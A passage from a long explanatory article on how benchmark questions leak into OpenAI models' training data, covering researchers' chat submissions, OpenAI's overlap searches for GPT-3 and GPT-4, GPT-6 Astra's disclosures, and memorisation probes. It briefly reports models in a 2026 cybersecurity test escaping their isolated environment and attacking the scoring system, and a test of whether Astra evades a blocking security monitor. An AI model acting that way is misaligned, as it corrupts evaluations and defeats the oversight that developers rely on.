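- API customers can agree to share their data, and OpenAI rewards them for it. Those who share their evaluations get up to seven free runs a week, and some who share ordinary traffic get a daily allowance of free use.

OpenAI says in *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* that shared data helps to "inform future evaluation and training of models". An evaluation often includes the labels as well as the questions, so a tester who accepts the free runs may be giving OpenAI the correct answers.

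#### How much test data researchers sent

In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, published in February 2024, Simone Balloccu and three colleagues at Charles University in Prague estimated how much benchmark data had reached OpenAI through the chat window. They searched five online databases of research papers and the proceedings of major language-processing conferences for tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The search ran from late November 2022 to early October 2023 and included work from other fields, such as medicine and psychology. It also included unreviewed preprints, because OpenAI receives the questions whether or not a journal accepts the paper.

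The search produced 255 papers. The group set aside 43 that contained little or no evaluation and analyzed the other 212, of which 70 had passed peer review.

The group used OpenAI's terms to decide whether a paper had leaked data. They counted data as leaked if the researchers had used the chat window, and as not leaked if they had used the API. A few teams had used both, so the group used successive drafts of their papers to work out which data had gone through the chat window. Researchers could ask OpenAI not to train on their chats, but the group found no sign that any had.

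They then recorded which dataset each paper used, which part of it and how many examples. If a paper did not mention taking a sample, they assumed that its authors had entered everything. This assumption is fairly plausible because programmers soon built unofficial tools to automate the chat window, and many of the papers mention them. If several papers used the same dataset, the group counted only the largest submission, assuming that it contained the smaller ones.

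Of the 212 papers, 90 (about 42%) had leaked data in this sense, sending ChatGPT 4,714,753 examples from 263 datasets. For 142 datasets, researchers had entered more than 95% of the part they used, and for 66 they had entered less than 5%. ChatGPT received almost all of the SemEval test set of tweets from the stance-detection study. Most of the 90 papers date from before the API opened in March 2023, but a considerable number of researchers still used the chat window as late as September, many because it was free.

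Only about 5.6% of the 4.7 million examples, or some 264,000, came from parts that the papers identified as test sets or as development sets, which researchers use to tune a system before the final test. About 93.8% came from datasets that the papers treated as a whole, without separating training data from test data, so the total is not a count of test questions alone.

The survey counts the data that researchers sent under terms that allowed training, so it does not show that OpenAI trained on any of it. OpenAI may have used only a small share of its chats, and Balloccu and colleagues had no way to see which. But the count misses unpublished experiments, prompts that researchers tried out beforehand, and API data from before March 2023.

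#### Why typed questions could matter more than crawled ones

Balloccu and colleagues argue that these questions would be especially useful as training data because they come with instructions. They cite Shi and Lipani (2023), who found that training on text with instructions improved a model's performance even without the labels. In several of the surveyed papers, the researchers did give ChatGPT the labels, either in worked examples in the prompt or in reference answers for it to grade against.

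OpenAI would also have trouble filtering out such material. The test question sits inside a longer prompt, and researchers who study robustness deliberately change its wording, so a search for the original text can miss it.

OpenAI can receive even a benchmark kept off the web when someone tests ChatGPT on it. Some of the tests in the survey were unreleased custom sets, including exams in medicine, physics and law. Once their makers had typed them into ChatGPT, OpenAI may have been the only other organization with a copy.

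According to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 by having human labelers judge both models' replies to 5,214 prompts that people had sent through ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI first removed prompts that were very short, very common or had sensitive content. Most benchmark questions would have passed those filters. This was an evaluation, and OpenAI does not report training on the results, but it shows that OpenAI's paid labelers could see a question typed by a user.

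### Material written for post-training

A paid trainer who needs a difficult chemistry question for a sample conversation might copy one and its solution from a public benchmark, and OpenAI might not notice. It is unknown whether any trainer has done this for ChatGPT.

OpenAI searched GPT-4's pretraining data for exam questions but not its post-training data, reasoning that the post-training data was so much smaller that it was unlikely to contain any particular question. That argument would be convincing if the data were a random sample of text, but it is weaker for material that people write specifically to teach a model to answer questions well.

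OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams, and its average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. If trainers had supplied many of those questions with their answers, the average should have risen more. This is some indirect evidence that they didn't, but it applies only to those exams and to GPT-4 as it was in early 2023.

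Post-training can also expose a model to the hidden checks that grade a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier audit of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a benchmark of computer tasks called Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of Bach but does not specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test enforces.

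That example is weak evidence on its own, because choral writing has conventional ranges that a model could know from textbooks. The overall counts are more suggestive. During normal work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. These counts suggest exposure but don't establish it, because an automatic judge made them and a more capable model may guess better.

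### Paraphrases and translations in synthetic data

Developers also use language models to write training text, called synthetic data, for either stage of training. OpenAI reports that it increasingly does this, and mentions synthetic prompts and multilingual examples. If a test question is in the source material, the model may produce a reworded or translated copy with the answer. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions brought a small model up to GPT-4's level.

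Soofi S, an open German-English model, was trained on rephrased and machine-translated questions from GPQA, a science benchmark. Its developers disclosed this in July 2026, in a revision of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). They had meant to use only training sets, but their software selected files labeled "train", and GPQA's only file has that label by default.

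The developers saw nothing unusual in the scores. On the hardest part of GPQA, the model's score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the training phase in which they added the data, a gain within the range for other benchmarks. Outsiders found the problem by reading the training data, which the developers had published. Nobody outside OpenAI could find a similar mistake in ChatGPT that way, because its training data is not public.

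### Looking up answers during the test

A chatbot with web access can also find a benchmark's answers during the test. Unlike training exposure, this affects only that run. Choosing questions written after the training cutoff doesn't prevent it, because a search can reach pages published since then.

Angulo and colleagues point out that switching off web search does not always keep a model from finding the answers. In a programming test, the model's files may include the project's version history, which may contain the correct fix. A capable enough model may also get past the restrictions. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into outside computer systems. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key there, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system.

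## What has OpenAI disclosed about overlap between its training data and the tests?

Only OpenAI can search ChatGPT's training data for test questions. It published the results of such a search for GPT-3 in 2020 and for GPT-4 in 2023. Neither the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, nor the public summary of its training data reports one.

### The GPT-3 search

OpenAI tried to delete test material from the training data for GPT-3, the predecessor of the GPT-3.5 series on which it built the first ChatGPT. Before training, it searched the data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark and removed each match and some of the surrounding text. A bug made the deletion fail on long documents such as books. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI kept the version trained on the faulty data and measured the remaining overlap.

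OpenAI flagged every test question that shared a run of words with GPT-3's training data, usually 8 to 13 words depending on the benchmark. It then compared GPT-3's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the unflagged questions alone. More than half of the questions were flagged in about a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed without them.

One reason is that many flags were false alarms. In DROP, a reading test with some arithmetic, the search flagged more than 90% of the questions. When OpenAI's researchers inspected the matches, they found the test's passages in the training data, but never the questions or answers. The model is given the passage during the test anyway, so having seen it in training helps little.

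On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 got 89.9% of the flagged questions right and 79.3% of the others. Memorization could explain the gap, but OpenAI found a similar pattern in a model 25 times smaller, which could memorize much less. It suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier but could not prove it, so it marked the PIQA score with an asterisk. OpenAI published no scores for several benchmarks made from Wikipedia articles or children's books, because they were almost entirely in the training data.

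### How OpenAI checked GPT-4

For GPT-4, OpenAI used a simpler search:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. Pick three random stretches of 50 characters from each question, or take the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Flag the question if any of the three occurs in the training data.
4. Remove the flagged questions and calculate the score again.

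For example, one 50-character stretch of the wedding question from the first section is "weddingguestsinPortElleryhadaslowpulseandfeltdizzy". If a web page in the training data reprints the question word for word, this stretch and every other one will match. If the page has "felt faint" instead of "felt dizzy", this stretch won't match, but one from later in the question still could.

OpenAI ran the search on exams such as the LSAT (the US law school admission test) and on standard AI benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, it estimated the overlap from 1,000 randomly chosen questions.

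| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-4's score | Questions flagged | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 86.4% | about 0.6% | not given |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 92.0% | about 1% | not given |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 67.0% | 25% | 65.58% |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 80.9 (F-score) | about 21% | 82.8, on a sample |

GPT-4 scored 82.5 on the whole DROP sample and 82.8 without the flagged questions, so removing them made almost no difference.

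Contamination could have mattered on MMLU or GSM8K only if the search missed leaked questions. Even if GPT-4 answered every question in the leaked 1% of GSM8K correctly from memory, it must still have scored 91.9% on the rest.

### Misses and false alarms

OpenAI acknowledges that the search can err in both directions. It can miss a leaked question if the copy in the training data differs slightly from the test question. It can also flag a question whose answer never leaked, because it checked only the question or its accompanying text. The search covered only the pretraining data, not the post-training data.

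Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They argued that it would miss a test problem if the copy in the training data had different names and numbers.

That is true of short questions but not always of long ones. Suppose a copy of the wedding question changes the number of guests, the town and the number of hours, all in the first half. The second half still contains unchanged stretches of 50 characters, so if OpenAI draws its three stretches at random, it will flag the question about three times in four. A copy is certain to go unflagged only if it has a change at least every 50 characters, or roughly every ten words. A full paraphrase or a translation would meet that condition, and so would many math problems with new numbers.

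Narayanan and Kapoor recommend comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts, with similar lists for similar meanings. This would catch many paraphrases, but someone would have to decide how similar is too similar, and they concede in AI Snake Oil that there is no objective answer. They also point out that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. On that view, training on past exam questions could make GPT-4 look more useful to lawyers than it is, even if the test questions are different.

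Some of the exam questions that OpenAI's search flagged were probably false alarms. For the written parts of the AP exams, which American high school students take for college credit, OpenAI used the 2022 questions. Students took those exams in May 2022, after GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021, but the search still flagged all three essay questions in English literature and all three in English language. OpenAI may have included a little newer text in the training data, but it seems more likely that the search matched standard instructions or the published passages that the essays were about.

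### Why GPT-4 did worse on the flagged LSAT questions

The search flagged 39 of the 100 multiple-choice questions on the LSAT. GPT-4 got 25 of those right (64.10%) and 51 of the other 61 (83.61%). Removing the flagged questions would have raised its LSAT score from 163 to 169, or from about the 88th percentile of test takers to the 97th. OpenAI's rule was to publish the lower of the two scores, so it published 163.

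Training on a question is unlikely to make a model worse at it. The gap of 19.5 points is slightly larger than the 95% margin of about 18 points for groups of this size, so it could be luck, but the flagged questions were probably harder. That breaks an assumption behind the formula for inflation in the first section, which requires the leaked questions to be as hard as the rest. The gap between the two groups is really a sum:

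score on flagged questions − score on the others = gain from exposure + effect of difficulty

The LSAT figures give the total, −19.5 points, but not the two parts. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 would have got 50% of the flagged questions right without exposure. Exposure would then have added 14 points on those questions and 5.5 points on the whole test, and OpenAI's table would look the same.

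Separating the two parts would require another measure of how hard the flagged questions are, such as the share of human test takers who get each one right. The smaller model served this purpose in the GPT-3 search. OpenAI's tables for GPT-4 include no such comparison.

### How the HumanEval figure hides a gap

On HumanEval, GPT-4 did better on the flagged problems. OpenAI lists the "degradation" as −2.12%, which sounds negligible. The figure comes from

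(65.58 − 67.0) / 67.0 = −2.12%

This compares the unflagged problems with the whole benchmark, which includes them. If *f* is the score on the flagged quarter, then

0.25 × *f* + 0.75 × 65.58 = 67.0

which gives *f* ≈ 71%. GPT-4 therefore solved about 71% of the flagged problems and 66% of the others, a gap of nearly six points.

If *e* is the share of flagged questions, the unflagged score differs from the total score by only *e* times the gap between the flagged and unflagged scores. This difference measures how much the total would change without the flagged questions, here 1.4 points, but it is a poor guide to whether exposure helps on the questions that leaked. On the AP macroeconomics exam, GPT-4 got all four flagged questions right and 73% of the other 26. In OpenAI's table, this 27-point gap appears as a degradation of −4.68%.

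The exam table's caption is also confusing because it defines degradation as the unflagged score minus the flagged score. For the LSAT, that difference would be 19.5, but the table lists 10.01%, which is the change relative to the total.

The HumanEval gap is too small to show whether exposure helped GPT-4. The benchmark has 164 problems, of which about 41 were flagged. With so few problems, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 16 points either way, so exposure could have raised GPT-4's success on the flagged problems by 20 points or not at all.

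### Was contamination a "substantive confounder"?

OpenAI concluded from the exam results that contamination was "not a substantive confounder", because removing the contaminated questions usually changed scores only slightly and raised them about as often as it lowered them.

In 33 exam sections with a degradation figure and at least one flagged question, GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions in 17, worse in 15 and equally well in one. That is a nearly even split, but the count gives a section with one flagged question the same weight as one with 200.

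The multiple-choice sections allow a better test because the table gives enough detail to combine their results. Twenty-six of these sections have both flagged and unflagged questions. They include about 520 flagged questions, 200 of them from a single medical exam. The test compares GPT-4's scores on the two groups within each section, then averages the differences, giving more weight to sections with more questions of both kinds. GPT-4 scored about two points lower on the flagged questions, with a rough 95% margin of error of four points either way.

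This supports OpenAI on a narrow point. Exposure did not give GPT-4 a large average advantage on the questions that the search flagged, unless those questions were harder than the rest, as they were on the LSAT. False alarms weaken even this finding, because if only half of the flagged questions had leaked, a six-point gain on those would appear as a three-point gain across the group.

Missed leaks are a more serious problem, because the method treats every unflagged question as clean. If a whole exam leaked in reworded form and the search flagged only a third of it, GPT-4 would do equally well on both groups and the table would show no degradation. The comparison is also impossible for the three essay sections where the search flagged every question, because there were no unflagged questions to compare them with.

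OpenAI tested GPT-4 on two sets of questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on a set that had been kept secret and 95.6% on a public set that OpenAI had excluded from training. Nearly equal scores on two sets with different safeguards are better evidence against inflated scores than a text search can provide.

### BIG-bench and its canary string

The same search turned up the accidental BIG-bench leak described in the previous section. BIG-bench's creators had tried to prevent such leaks by adding a notice to the benchmark's files that the data did not belong in training sets, along with a canary string, a long random code that should not occur anywhere else. A developer can search for the code and remove every document that contains it.

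The canary string keeps test questions out of training data only if the developer searches for it and every copy of the questions still includes it. Someone who pastes a few BIG-bench questions into a blog post will probably leave the string out, and a program that converts the files to another format may drop it too. OpenAI does not mention the string in the GPT-4 report, so it is unclear whether the company failed to filter for it or trained on copies that lacked it.

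Outsiders can also use a canary string, by giving a model the first few characters and checking whether it completes the rest. A correct completion shows that the string was in the training data. But people also quote the string in discussions of contamination, so it may have been in the training data without any of the test questions.

OpenAI avoided an inflated score by leaving BIG-bench out of its results, but it did not say how much of the benchmark had leaked. Prabhu, in *Added Contamination Evidence from GPT4 Tech Report using String matching on GPT-4*, added the case to a public database of contamination reports. Because OpenAI gave no figure, the entry assumes that 100% of BIG-bench was contaminated, although OpenAI had mentioned only portions of it. The entry makes the same assumption about the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, from which OpenAI had held some examples back. Readers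 of the database could easily mistake these 100% figures for measurements.

In the same discussion, Prabhu noted that Anthropic had published no evidence on contamination for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI's search had faults, but it gave outsiders figures they could check and criticize.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026) raises the possibility of contamination for one group of tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected such results, so it built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

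Contamination may explain part of this 61-point drop, but there are other explanations. The new version has only 20 vulnerabilities, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A footnote on the page says some of them may not allow the kind of attack the test requires, so a score of 100% may be impossible. With so few vulnerabilities, the score also has a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way, depending on which ones OpenAI happened to pick.

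The new version may also have some exposure. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives May 2026 as the approximate end of web crawling, but adds that OpenAI collected some training data as late as 6 August. That later data could have included reports on a vulnerability from June.

The original test was a poor guide to how often Astra would succeed with new vulnerabilities, but it correctly ranked Astra above the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% on the original test to 5.5% on the new one, or to 11.5% when OpenAI loosened a limit on the number of steps. Astra remained well ahead in either case.

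The launch page has no similar check for the well-known academic tests. It lists a score of 96.0% for Astra on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that anyone can download, but doesn't estimate how many of them were in the training data. It also leaves out a score with suspect questions removed, which OpenAI gave for HumanEval in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI has examined one other public benchmark for contamination, the programming test SWE-bench Verified, by checking what models could reproduce from it.

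#### The training summary and the system card

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's summary for Astra is more specific about sources than the GPT-4 report. It lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), academic and technical repositories, source code, ChatGPT conversations, synthetic data and material written by professionals. According to the summary, the text totals more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

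The summary describes filters for personal information, duplicates, illegal content and websites known for piracy. It does not mention a filter for benchmarks or a search for overlap with them. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the form's optional box for other information about data processing. OpenAI may still have filtered out benchmarks, since the form has no question about them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, has a short section on training data that mentions filtering but not test questions. Elsewhere, the card briefly describes steps OpenAI took to keep some safety tests separate from the training data. One of these tests measures whether Astra tries to get around a security monitor that has blocked it. OpenAI states that it built this test after Astra had finished training and did not use it in training. For another test, which measures resistance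 to malicious prompts, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with a system it had not used to produce training data.

A day after the launch, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had changed several of the published scores. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the system card's results on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had configured them wrongly. The card now lists Astra's score on the professional version as 64.7, while the launch page lists 63.4. This 1.3-point difference is about as large as the effect of removing a quarter of the HumanEval problems, so anyone looking for a contamination effect of that size needs to know how each score was produced.

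### How often do developers report contamination checks?

In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues published an audit of 41 documents: 12 system cards from AI developers, 20 papers that introduced benchmarks and 9 reports by outside evaluators. Two people who had not helped design the study read each document independently. They found the first capability score in the main text and recorded whether the document reported eight things about it fully, partly or not at all. Five of the eight were the audit's types of contamination: direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired.

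Angulo and colleagues left out three documents and found that 5% of the remaining 38 fully reported a control for direct contamination, such as an overlap search or a private test set. Another 16% mentioned the subject without enough detail. None covered all five types. None of the 12 system cards mentioned a control for direct contamination of its first score. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report would probably have counted as full reporting by the same standard.

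The audit examined only the first score in each document, so a system card could have described a check on a later benchmark and still been recorded as describing none. Angulo and colleagues chose this rule to capture typical practice, because developers may document one test in a card much better than the others.

The two readers often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

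κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The audit used a version that gives partial credit when two ratings are close. Across the eight items, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. When one reader rated five documents a second time, their agreement with their earlier ratings was 0.84.

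Some of the low kappa values are misleading. On derivative contamination, the readers gave the same rating to 79% of the documents, but kappa was 0.00. Nearly every rating was "absent", so two people rating at random in those proportions would have agreed about as often. The disagreement over acquired contamination was more substantial. In 10 of the 18 disputed cases, the readers differed on whether the question applied, for example because they disagreed on whether the model could look up answers during the test.

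One author, who knew the expected results, settled the disputed ratings, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding that developers rarely report contamination checks is more reliable, because even partial mentions of direct contamination were uncommon and the system cards had none.

#### A form to accompany each score

Angulo and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a score attach a form with four fields. They illustrate it with a benchmark in which a model has to find the gene behind a rare disease.

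| Field | What the tester reports | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Separate scores for different groups of questions | Four groups of cases, each with its size and margin of error |
| Elicitation budget | The software around the model, its settings and the number of attempts | A fixed version of the software and one attempt per question |
| Contamination controls | A status for each of the five types | Derivative: not controlled, because the questions come from published case reports |
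| Regeneration | Whether others can generate new questions of the same kind | No; only the finished questions are public |

The status for each type of contamination can be "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". A tester who enters "unknown" should say whether nobody could find out, the tester didn't check, or the information is confidential.

The form comes with a program that flags weak entries, and it flags one in the example. The testers entered "controlled" for acquired contamination because they had switched off network access and read the records of what the model did. But they had not monitored from outside whether the model stayed within its restrictions, so under the form's rules the entry should be "unknown".

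## Can ChatGPT be made to reproduce test questions it has memorised?

ChatGPT can be made to reproduce test questions from some benchmarks. In 2023 it recited labeled examples from several public datasets on request, and in February 2026 OpenAI published a case in which GPT-5.2 reproduced the key line of a programming task's reference solution. Anyone who can use the chatbot can look for such evidence without access to OpenAI's training data. A recited question is much better evidence of exposure than a high score, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score.

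### Why a recited question is strong evidence

A model that is good at a task will score well on a test, but skill won't let it reproduce arbitrary details of a question it has never seen. Suppose a tester types "Nineteen wedding guests in", the first four words of the wedding question from the first section, and ChatGPT continues with "Port Ellery had a slow pulse and felt dizzy". A doctor might guess the symptoms but not the town, which the question's author made up.

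The strength of the evidence depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose a model that has never seen a question would guess each next word correctly half the time. Its chance of getting 20 words in a row is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

If a model that trained on the question would recite those words one time in ten, it is about 100,000 times as likely to recite them as a model that didn't. By contrast, in the invented example about the stance-detection study, a rise in the score was only twice as likely with a leak as without one.

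If a text is so formulaic that a model could guess each word nine times out of ten, the model has about a 12% chance of guessing 20 words in a row, so a match is weak evidence of memorisation. Reproducing made-up names, unusual numbers or mistakes is better evidence than reproducing long stretches of ordinary prose.

### Asking ChatGPT for the dataset

About six months after ChatGPT's launch, Sainz, Campos and colleagues tried the most direct method in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* They named a dataset, one of its parts and a file format, and asked ChatGPT for the first examples.

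ChatGPT has been made to reproduce examples from CoNLL-03, a 2003 benchmark in which a program labels the people, places and organizations in news text. It reproduced the first training example, which begins "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", with every label correct. It also produced examples from the validation and test sets, including annotators' mistakes such as "China" labeled as a person. A model labeling the text itself would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

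At least three papers had already used CoNLL-03 to test ChatGPT or another closed OpenAI model with few or no worked examples. ChatGPT's F-score was almost 9 points higher in a paper from May 2023 than in one from February, and Sainz and colleagues did not know why.

Reciting a dataset's first example is weak evidence that a model has seen the rest, because people often quote that example. When the group searched ROOTS, the open training corpus of the BLOOM model, it found the first sentence of CoNLL-03 with its labels and nothing else from the dataset. A model trained on that corpus could recite the sentence without having seen any test questions. ChatGPT's reproduction of the test set is better evidence, but the group did not report in its post how many test examples ChatGPT got right.

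ChatGPT also gave accurate examples from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. For ACE05, another news dataset, it produced the right format and plausible document numbers but invented the example. Sainz and colleagues labeled such cases "suspicious" and argued that they still showed ChatGPT had trained on the dataset, but it could have learned the format from papers or documentation. In their public database, the *LM Contamination Index*, they use "suspicious" more cautiously, for cases with signs of contamination but no clear evidence.

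### Completing half an example

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave the model part of an example and used two different prompts to ask for the rest. The "guided instruction" named the dataset and the part of it the example came from, and asked for the exact wording. The "general instruction" asked only for a suitable completion. If naming the dataset brought the completion closer to the original, they took this as a sign that the model had memorized the dataset.

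One example came from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The first half of the pair describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." With the guided instruction, GPT-4 completed the pair with "The cat waited at the top", which matches the dataset exactly. With the general instruction, it wrote a longer sentence about the cat being at the top of the tree after the chase.

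Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain such an improvement, but a model that had read a description of WNLI could produce the right sentence here without having seen this pair. The second sentence of a WNLI pair typically repeats part of the first with a noun in place of a pronoun, and the model could apply that rule.

They tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023 on seven datasets, using ten random examples from the training part of each and ten from the test or validation part. They tried two ways of deciding whether a part was contaminated:

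- They calculated how closely the completions matched the originals, in wording or in meaning, and checked whether the guided prompt gave a significantly better average.
- They had GPT-4 compare each guided completion with the original, and counted the part as contaminated if at least one was an exact match or at least two were nearly exact.

Two human experts also applied the second rule. For GPT-4, they flagged 7 of the 14 dataset parts, including test or validation examples from WNLI and two news datasets, AG News and XSum. For GPT-3.5, they flagged only the XSum test set.

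The GPT-4 judge agreed with the experts on all 14 parts for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5, which the paper reports as accuracies of 100% and 92.86%. This agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognize a match, but it doesn't show that the matches came from contamination, because the experts read the same completions and also had no access to the training data. For GPT-3.5, the judge flagged nothing, so its score is the same as that of someone who answered "clean" every time.

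The evidence is more convincing where the training data was known. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had not been able to recite, and it then reproduced at least one example from each exactly. They also got GPT-4 to produce at least two nearly exact questions from the training set of GSM8K, a math benchmark that OpenAI had disclosed using in training. The method can therefore detect real exposure. To learn how often it wrongly reports exposure, they would have needed datasets that GPT-4 had certainly never seen.

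Ten examples are also too few to estimate how much of a dataset leaked. If the model can recite a share *s* of the examples, the chance that a random ten include at least one of those is

1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰

If the model can recite 5% of a benchmark's examples, a test of ten randomly chosen examples has only about a 40% chance of including one it can recite, so the test would usually miss the leak. If the model recites one of the ten, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%.

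### Restoring a hidden wrong answer

In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested for memorisation by hiding one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and telling the model to fill it in from its knowledge of the benchmark. They hid a wrong option because a capable model can often work out the right one, but is unlikely to guess a particular wrong one when many are possible.

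One question requires picking the threat to the United States that is *not* a nonstate actor, and the correct answer is China. When option C was hidden, ChatGPT filled it in as "Drug traffickers", just as in the test. Other wrong answers, such as "terrorist groups" or "hackers", would also have fit.

To make guessing harder, Deng and colleagues removed questions with yes-or-no or true-or-false options, those with mathematical symbols, and those whose options closely resembled each other. They then counted how often each model restored the hidden option word for word:

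| Benchmark | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 | LLaMa 2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 52% | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 12% | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 9% | 12% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

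The MMLU results for the two OpenAI models stand out. General skill probably doesn't explain them, because GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5 but did only slightly better. The low scores of the two open models, LLaMa and Mistral, are less informative, because some open models may have misunderstood the task. Deng and colleagues observed that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer whatever the instructions said. As a check, the group trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

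GPT-4's 57% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's search, which flagged only about 0.6% of MMLU's questions, so one of the two figures must be a poor measure of how many of the questions GPT-4 had seen. The search may have missed leaked questions, Deng's group may have tested a later version of GPT-4, and some wrong options may have been guessable despite the filters.

A second version of the test hid a key word in a TruthfulQA question, as in "Where did [blank] cookies originate?" GPT-4 found the missing word 17% of the time, and 29% of the time when the prompt included the web address of the question's source. Deng and colleagues count the address as a hint that brings out memorized material, but an address can contain the missing word. A link to an article on fortune cookies, for example, could let GPT-4 fill the blank without having memorized the question.

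Researchers still use the hidden-option test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three reproduced the hidden option much more often on existing public benchmarks in machine learning and finance than on newly generated questions in the same fields. The new questions provide a baseline for guessing that the 2023 test lacked, but their wrong options may simply be harder to guess.

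### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI has also tested whether its own models can recite benchmark material. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, partly because models could reproduce the benchmark's solutions.

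The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and has to change the code to solve it. Hidden tests then check the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that everything else still works. The reference solution is the change the project's own programmers made.

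Some of these tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months before February 2026, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

#### How GPT-5 questioned the other models

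OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the set.

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID number, its description, the reference solution and the hidden tests.
2. It had up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. It could change its questions and instructions, and could also write the opening words of the other model's reply.
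3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong".
4. For each "strong" case, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce the reference solution or specific wording from the description for certain tasks.

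#### The Django example

The published example for GPT-5.2 is a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django was making an unnecessary database query when someone tried to log in without a username. GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2 with the task's ID and the hint "shouldn't make a database query when username is None" (`None` is Python's term for a missing value), to get the full sentence and the code change.

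GPT-5.2 completed the sentence and named the right file and function. It also wrote the line at the heart of the reference solution:

`if username is None or password is None`

In that case, the function should stop before it reaches the database. The hint mentions the username but not a password, so the password is the best evidence of memorisation.

GPT-5.2's answer differs slightly from the reference solution, although OpenAI describes it as exact. Django's programmers put the check after two lines that look for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put it before those lines, and called its own version approximate. That order could stop people from logging in by email even when their details were correct. GPT-5.2 remembered the line but not where it belonged, so a copy of its answer could have failed the hidden tests.

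### Did the models memorize the benchmark or the public code?

GPT-5.2 could have learned that line without being trained on SWE-bench. Django's programmers added the line to Django itself, so every later copy of the code that a web crawler or code archive picks up includes it. A model trained on that code would have had the solution in its training data, but not necessarily the task.

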